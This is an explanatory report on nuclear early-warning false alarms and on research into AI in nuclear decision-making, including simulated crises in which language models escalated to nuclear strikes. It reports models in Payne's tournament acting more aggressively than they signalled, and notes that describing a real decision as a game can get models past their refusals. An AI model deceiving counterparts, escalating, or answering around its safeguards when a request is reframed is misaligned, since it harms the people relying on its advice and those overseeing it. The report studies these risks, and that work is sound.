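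*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports on an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

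The sensors had detected nothing, the missiles on the displays followed no sensible sequence, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly all landed already, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a report from Brown to Carter. NORAD's screen, which received its data by another route, stayed clear throughout.

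The alarm lasted about half an hour. NORAD then installed a program to catch a repeat of the error, but it missed the same fault on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD later took the missile counts out of its line-check messages and added error checks to outgoing warnings. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Now they usually had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first.

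During one of these alarms, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he heard that the warning was false. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, though other accounts place it in June 1980.

Officials drew different conclusions from the same events. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the bad data correctly. GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

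### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that a missile had left a base in the United States, followed by four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command center south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

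Petrov reported a false alarm. By his own account, he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he did not trust a system that had only recently entered service. Operators watching the satellite's images could not see any missiles. Ground radars later confirmed that none were coming. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

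Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors or the radars might have caught the error without him. But the radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, so if he had reported that the attack was real, his report would have gone unchallenged for several minutes. His main argument, that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles, was also not certain, since a larger attack could have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders.

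### How much an alarm proves

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences, about two a week, held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms in those 18 months went to the next level, which brings in more senior officers, and none reached the level that brings in the president.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why an accurate sensor can still produce mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the sensor never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

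*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a million and *f* is one in 10,000, since nobody knows the true values. Over a million days, the sensor would give about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a crisis that makes an attack a hundred times more likely, the same sensor, with the same accuracy, would give about as many real alarms as false ones, and the chance would rise to about 50 percent.

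The officers in 1960 who took Khrushchev's location into account were roughly estimating *p*. Petrov had more reason than they did to take his alarm seriously, since relations between the American and Soviet governments were much worse in 1983.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rate, both sensors would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both on an ordinary day would be about 99 percent likely to be real. But if half of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, that likelihood falls to about 2 percent.

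| Illustrative chance that an alarm is real | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors, half of false alarms shared | 2% | 67% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 50% | 99% |
| Two independent sensors | 99% | 99.99% |

If the sensors share even one false alarm in a hundred, the chance on an ordinary day drops from 99 percent to 50 percent.

The assumed error rate is generous compared with 1979 and 1980, when there were four higher-level alarms in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. At that rate, and with the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, only about one such alarm in 7,300 would be real.

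### What AI could add

Whether early warning already uses AI depends on how AI is defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, counts programs that follow rules written by people as AI. By that definition, AI already helps combine data for American early warning. Machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in examples, is probably still being explored there. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, sees no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but expects it to enter neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems.

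In early warning, machine learning could detect a faint signal in a large amount of noise, classify the object that produced it, and combine reports from many sensors into one account of what is happening.

There is a serious argument that AI would reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Another program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, and a third could monitor the sensors for unusual readings that suggest a fault. People have trouble doing any of this quickly when data arrive from dozens of sources.

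AI would probably be most useful for routine detections. Rocket launches, missile tests, fires and falling debris happen often enough to provide plenty of examples for training a program to tell them apart. Fewer mistakes on these events would leave officers more time for ambiguous cases.

It is less clear that AI would have prevented the four famous alarms. Nobody had programmed the Thule computer to account for the moon because nobody had thought of it, and a machine-learning system trained without examples of the moon could have made the same mistake. A fault-detection program might have caught the random 2s in 1980, but a better message format also solved that problem. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any proposed AI system with simpler changes that might achieve as much at lower risk.

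### Why warning systems are hard to test

No country has launched a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one. Designers can train a program on test launches and on missiles fired in conventional wars, but for a mass attack they have to use simulations. Simulations reflect only their creators' expectations of an attack, so a program might learn to recognise attacks that fit those expectations and fail when a real opponent does something else.

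Very low error rates also take a long time to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They can replay old recordings much faster, but the recordings will not include conditions that have never occurred. Replacing the software partway through would mean starting again, unless the new version behaved exactly like the old one.

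Opponents can also interfere by altering a signal in ways that people would not notice but that make a program misread it, or by slipping false examples into the program's training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that such attacks could distort early-warning analysis and spread unnoticed through a large model that nobody fully understands. An attacker would usually want to hide missiles, but might also cause false alarms for weeks before a strike so that tired officers dismiss the real alarm.

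A program's high confidence rating does not protect against these errors. The computers in 1960 and 1983 gave their false warnings the highest ratings, and a learning program can also give high ratings to signals unlike its training examples. Even a program that works properly can give a misleading score. Suppose designers train it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it rates a new signal 99 percent likely to be an attack. The score means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce that signal. If the chance of an attack was one in a million beforehand, the signal raises it to only about one in 10,000.

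An officer who sees "99 percent" on a screen cannot tell whether the designers have corrected for this. If the program also cannot show which features of the signal led to its score, the officer can check little in the few minutes available.

### One picture from many sensors

The table shows why using AI to combine sensor data may be risky, even though it sounds like the safest use of the technology. Radars are a useful check on satellites only if the data from each are assessed separately before somebody compares the conclusions.

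A program that combines satellite and radar data can make the two sensors' warnings less independent. It might learn from its training examples that a radar echo usually follows a satellite warning, and start to classify faint radar noise as a missile whenever the satellite reports a launch. The radar would then appear to confirm the satellite's warning, when the radar result partly depended on that warning. A flaw in the program, or a false signal that an opponent designed for it, could also make it misread both sensors at once. In the illustrative example, the chance that a double alarm is real would then fall from 99 percent towards 2 percent, while the screen would still show that both sensors agreed.

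In 1979 and 1980, officers found the errors by comparing NORAD's processed picture with data that came directly from the sensors. If every command post had received only the processed picture, the officers would have lost their best evidence that it was wrong. A combined display is much safer if the original readings stay visible beside it and arrive by a different route. Designers could also use separate programs for the satellites and the radars, train them on different data, and let people compare the results.

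Shanahan adds that errors can spread beyond the system that made them. If an intelligence program wrongly reports that an enemy is moving its missiles, a warning officer may take the next ambiguous signal more seriously, without knowing that software produced the first report. In the formula, the false report has raised *p*. The officer would then treat the report and the signal as two pieces of evidence for an attack, although the report was a mistake.

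### Whether people would catch the error

In all four cases people overruled the machine or waited for better evidence, but experiments suggest that this is hard to rely on. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid, which failed to mention certain events. They responded correctly to only 59 percent of these events, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their instruments correctly showed that it was wrong.

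In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After some practice, participants gave a first answer. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, described with more or less confidence. Participants could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared these changes with each participant's knowledge of and experience with AI.

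People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants were also more easily swayed when the task was difficult, and less so when they were confident in their own ability.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no colleagues to consult. Warning officers train for years and work in teams, so they may do better. The experiment did not test political leaders, but its results suggest more reason to worry about them and their advisers, many of whom have probably used AI enough to be impressed by it without learning how it fails.

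During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. Its operators were trained soldiers and were formally in control, but they had very little time to question the classification.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Officers who have seen a program make several mistakes may ignore it when it is right, as Brown worried in 1980. If a program works well for years, officers may lose the skill to judge raw data without it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, to find out how people would behave.

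### What the Pentagon is asking for

The Pentagon is looking for software to combine sensor data on a large scale. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Defense Innovation Unit request for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, calls for a system that merges live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. New data should appear on the screen within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software should also find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

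Some of the requirements address the problems above. The software must show its reasoning, give confidence scores and record where its data came from, which would help an officer notice that two reports share a source. It must also distinguish objects that are close together, which existing tools struggle to do.

Other requirements leave the human role open. The alerts should be usable whether an analyst takes part in each step, a person only supervises, or the work is fully automated. The software should also send its results directly to other machines that support command and control. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the project with missile defence, where operators have few interceptors and must decide quickly when to use them. A system that tracks missile threats could easily influence nuclear warning, although the request does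 not state that the software will be part of it.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision and for those that carry it out. If officials keep that promise, a fully automated alert should not reach the president without a person assessing it, but that person might have no independent evidence to check it against. Cotton also said, according to Hays, that the command needs data scientists with AI expertise.

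Faster software would save less time than the two-second target suggests, because ground radars still could not detect the missiles until they rose above the horizon. Under a policy of launch on warning, a president might therefore still have to decide before the radar reports came in.

Specialists at a Federation of American Scientists workshop said that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI. They saw this as a chance to set rules before newer equipment arrives, and knew of no official guidance for deciding where AI should be allowed.

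## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

Software can influence a nuclear decision without being part of an early-warning system or controlling a weapon. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can draft the assessment an adviser presents or the list of options a leader chooses from. Researchers cannot observe such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested models in simulated crises. The models almost never use nuclear weapons in some of these experiments and nearly always do in others. Much of this difference comes from the experiments' design.

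### Military use of language models

The US military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, during its January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). This led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude did not necessarily pick targets or recommend the raid, since military staff can use a language model for anything from translation to planning.

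More routine use had begun earlier. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reported that American national security agencies were using business versions of well-known models such as ChatGPT. Developers were also building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. Elbaum and Panter give the hypothetical example of a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

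The answer could reach a president in a few steps. The officer might edit the model's list, a commander might pick three options from it, and the head of STRATCOM might present them as the military's advice. Each of them can reject a suggestion, but the people after the officer may not know that a model wrote the list, and nobody is likely to consider an option it left out. During a missile attack, the president would choose from plans prepared years earlier. A model could therefore have more influence on those plans, or on a decision about first use that takes days, than on a launch conference that lasts a few minutes.

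Language models could also influence nuclear decisions through wargames, which planners use to explore how an opponent might respond. Models can play many more games than people can. But if they behave unlike real governments, planners could build those mistakes into war plans long before a crisis.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely reported experiment on how language models handle a simulated nuclear crisis. He told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but he expects human strategists to get advice from models more often as the models improve.

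### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter point out that the most aggressive model was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer.

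In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave teams drawn from 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts and models differ on nuclear use.

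Developers have long since replaced these models, but later researchers have reused Rivera's design. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, extended it from escalation to legal and moral conduct in war.

### Payne's tournament

In February 2026 Payne published the results of a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model faced each of the others six times and itself once. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

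On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Eight were concessions, one was a return to the starting positions, 11 were forms of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and the top ten were nuclear. The nuclear rungs ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The rungs in between included tactical use (a limited nuclear strike on a military target) and strategic threats, which put the enemy's major cities at risk.

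| Share of each model's 14 appearances that reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Because signals and actions were separate, Payne could measure deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, its actions were more aggressive than its signals in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than its signals even at low levels.

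The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well by assuming that past behaviour would continue, but they failed when it changed. In two games, Gemini predicted restraint or a further threat, citing how often GPT-5.2 had threatened more than it carried out. Both times, GPT-5.2's next move ended in an all-out nuclear attack. A planner who used a model to forecast an enemy's behaviour would have the same problem, because past behaviour is least reliable as a guide during a crisis.

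### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its typical highest rung was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical highest rung was between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. In a contest over mineral rights, its reasoning on the last turn was that it was behind and would have no later chance to recover. It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

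The change is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its four open-ended games against other models and in all eight of its games against them with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat would bring the overthrow of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Under either explanation, a model's restraint in a slow crisis is poor evidence that it would show restraint in a fast one. This matters when testing a model before military use, because the American launch procedure gives the president a deadline after which the silo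 missiles may be destroyed.

### Two all-out wars by accident

Payne included random accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear rung, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving the action up by one to three rungs, depending on how much risk of miscalculation the model had reported. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

Small chances add up over a game. If each nuclear move has a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* moves is

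1 − 0.9ⁿ.

After 19 such moves the chance is about 86 percent, which is also the share of Payne's games that had an accident.

A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini that had a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been warned of an enemy first strike. The other two cases were accidents. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, but the program changed both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities.

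A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The size of the jumps is a real weakness. There is no evidence for a fixed chance that strikes on troops will accidentally become an attack on a capital, though a crew might hit the wrong target or an enemy might mistake a small strike for a large one. If accidents had been limited to jumps of two rungs instead of three, one of the two would have stopped short of all-out war. Even so, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions that a single error could turn into all-out war.

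### The concessions no model chose

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which happened in about 7 percent of moves. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* calls this perhaps the most alarming result.

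The rules of Payne's game may explain much of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the rungs was bigger. A lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore lost territory immediately, and the rules included no negotiated settlement that could give the player something in return. In 1962, by contrast, Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in exchange for an American promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey.

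The rules of the games do not fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 repeatedly chose restraint in the open-ended games even though it was losing, so it was not simply trying to maximise territory. However, it never made even a symbolic concession.

Nuclear threats also rarely made the other side retreat. The opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a nuclear move of any kind, including a signal, and 18 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use or anything more severe. *Shall we play a game* gives the 25 percent figure for tactical use alone, which makes nuclear strikes look more effective than they were.

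### Which threshold the 95 percent refers to

Many headlines reported that AI had turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, but they used that figure for two different results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and at least one side did so in all 21. At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, also in 20 games.

King's College London put the signalling figure in its headline, but on the same page Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports the figure for tactical use. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 percent both for tactical use and for games in which at least one side signalled, but the second figure should be 100 percent. The claim that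 models *used* nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games therefore depends on counting tactical use.

That figure may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action at or above tactical use on the ladder, including strategic threats, which a side can make without firing anything. He found three cases of strategic threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those came from three different games in which neither side later used one, 17 games would remain, or 81 percent. Some of the remaining cases may also have been accidents, because the count includes actions that the program had moved up the ladder.

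### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), released in August by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much simpler format. Models answered multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences to raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

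In an escalation scenario, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

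The models were often inconsistent. The researchers ran each escalation prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that the answer could change, and one who asked several times could pass on whichever answer they preferred.

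Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent.

The models' advice depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. These differences may partly reflect real policies, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But in an earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues, described by Elbaum and Panter, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. That benchmark covered escalation in general and used older models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that a country's ranking in one test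 may not carry over to another.

Adding sentences to the prompt had smaller effects. Telling a model that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

Restraint in a crisis also did not predict support for arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM refused in 72 percent of answers. A government that tested a model only on crises could miss what the model would advise on arms control treaties.

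The multiple-choice format may have exaggerated these positions. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, proposing conditional cooperation instead, and in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its questions have no correct answers, so it can show that models differ from one another but not that they are more aggressive than people.

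### The same question in Japanese

Changing the language can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise an imaginary country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy its opponent, Beta, and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

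In the three versions of the scenario, Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it would win without a launch. Each model answered 30 times per version in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives some of the English and Japanese results.

| Share of answers that launched | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
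| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, far ahead | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100% | 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most cases regardless of language. The only models that launched less often in Japanese were those that did not launch in some of their English answers.

To test whether the translation's wording caused the effect, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the version in which Alpha was far ahead and told it to reason in Japanese. Claude launched in 37 percent of answers, compared with 93 percent when told to reason in English. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. But the instruction itself also had an effect, because Claude had launched in only 40 percent of the English answers when given no instruction about reasoning.

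The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs or millions of lives, although the prompt had not. In this version of the game, the models also launched less often when their English answers used moral vocabulary (1 of 13 answers, compared with 11 of 17 without it). Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have given the models different associations with nuclear weapons. This is plausible but unproven, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and the moral reasons a model gives alongside a decision may not have caused it.

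Switching languages would be a poor safeguard. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to launch in 53 percent of English answers and 100 percent of French and Portuguese answers. Governments using the same model in different languages might receive different advice about the same crisis.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make it safe. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

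Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 1.0 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 percent. Adding a short instruction to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut it by 57 percent, and a similar instruction to balance goals against risks cut it by 28 percent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction. They had already been rare, at an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or about six across eight nations and ten simulations. The nations still ended the 14 days with higher escalation scores than they started with.

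Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower claim that a user can instruct one small model to advise more restraint. A user who wants forceful options could presumably write the opposite instruction. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so their results cannot show that the advice was better.

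Lower temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. Having a model reflect in writing does not guarantee restraint either. The models in Payne's games had to assess the risk of miscalculation before every move. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and it threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

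### Why the rates differ so much

These experiments counted different things.

| What the models faced | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A whole crisis against another model | Games in which either side reached tactical use or above | 95% |
| One multiple-choice question | Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% |
| One multiple-choice question | Answers recommending a nuclear threat or use | 8–23% |
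| The last move of a game without retaliation | Answers that launched | 0–100% |
| Fourteen days among eight nations, with a small model | Share of all actions that were nuclear | About 0.25% |

A game with many moves gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had the same independent chance *r* of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

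1 − (1 − *r*)³¹.

The share would be 47 percent with *r* at 2 percent and 96 percent with *r* at 10 percent. Real moves are not independent, since one side's strike makes the other's more likely, but the formula shows how a fairly low rate per decision can produce a very high rate per game.

Payne's counts are consistent with this. He lists 28 moves at or above the tactical threshold that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 658 moves, or 11 percent. That is still well above the benchmark's rate of nuclear use, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 95 percent and 2 percent.

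Differences between the scenarios probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and could win by choosing a higher rung. Touchent's models could win immediately without risk. The models in the benchmark had no score to maximise and only had to give a recommendation.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much an experiment's design matters. It launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's games, crossed Payne's tactical threshold once in four open-ended games against other models, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of the benchmark's escalation answers. None of these figures is the model's general rate of nuclear use, so an official choosing a model for decision support would need a test that resembles the intended job.

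### Whether the games invite escalation

Payne's and Touchent's games arguably pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. Payne rewarded the higher rung of the escalation ladder, and some of his scenarios described nuclear action as the only way to survive. Touchent removed retaliation, the main reason a real leader would hesitate.

Results can differ from one game to another. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed two AI-controlled nuclear states in a crisis over a border dispute. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which counts against the idea that language models escalate whatever the circumstances. The result surprised League and Dawson, who had read Rivera's and Payne's studies, and they then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

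The objection applies less to the benchmark, which did not reward escalation, yet nuclear threats appeared in up to 22 percent of one model's answers. Real crises can also reward the side that seems more willing to escalate. A model that escalates only under pressure is still a problem, because officials would be most likely to consult it about nuclear weapons when under pressure themselves.

### Whether the models treat it as a game

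A model may recommend a nuclear strike in a game because the strike would kill no one. Touchent found that several of the nine models tested, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the prompt described an academic board game. A high launch rate in the game is therefore weak evidence that the same model would recommend a real strike.

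It is also weak evidence that the model would refuse. Military staffs spend much of their time on exercises and hypothetical plans, and a model that receives only text may be unable to tell an exercise from a crisis. Someone who wanted an answer could describe a real decision as a game, as Touchent did with an imaginary decision.

### Whether people would do better

Payne contrasts his results with the record of real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. It would be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game, but neither his study nor the benchmark does so. People also accept nuclear strikes in hypothetical wars. In surveys by Slovic and colleagues, support for a strike rose with the expected number of American deaths.

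Wargames with human players offer mixed evidence. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game involving the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, limited nuclear strikes led to all-out war. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War games and found that senior players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth's comparison suggests that models can be more aggressive than experts, though only in a conventional conflict.

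For decision support, it is more useful to compare officials who have a model's advice with similar officials who do not. An aggressive suggestion might not affect an experienced commander, or it might make a slightly milder option look moderate. A tired officer could also accept it because of automation bias. Jensen and colleagues list such experiments as future work.

### Whether the results still apply

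Developers have released newer models since these experiments, as Payne expected when he published. His 21 games were also too few to establish how even the three models he tested behave. The specific percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to what a current model would do.

The models' sensitivity to circumstances is more likely to last, because it appears in several model families and in experiments from 2024 to 2026. Newer models might be more consistent, but somebody would have to test that. A military's version of a model may also have its own instructions, documents and tools, so results for the public version may not apply to it. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each complete system separately.

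## Vulnerable forces, shorter decisions and automated retaliation

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no leader asked it for advice. If one country used AI to find another's mobile missiles, submarines or leaders, the threatened country might fear that an attack could destroy its weapons, or kill the people who can order their use, before it retaliated. It might respond by raising the alert level of its forces, giving junior commanders the authority to fire, or automating retaliation, each of which would leave less time to catch a mistake.

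Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and command system. The best recent evidence on whether AI helps with such attacks comes from the 2026 war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

### Finding a missile on a truck

Russia, China and North Korea put some of their nuclear missiles on trucks so that an attacker does not know where to aim. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that information about a launcher's location in a forest may be slightly out of date by the time a weapon arrives, so the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it.

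Some geometry shows why faster data processing matters. If a launcher moves at speed *v* and the information about its position is *t* hours old, it could be anywhere in an area of

π(*vt*)².

A mobile missile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres 30 minutes after it was last seen, compared with about 35 square kilometres after five minutes. Launchers need roads or firm ground, so the actual search areas are smaller. Software that reads satellite images in seconds can remove much of the delay in locating a launcher, but it cannot shorten an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight. Vaddi suggested that non-nuclear weapons already circling nearby could strike sooner.

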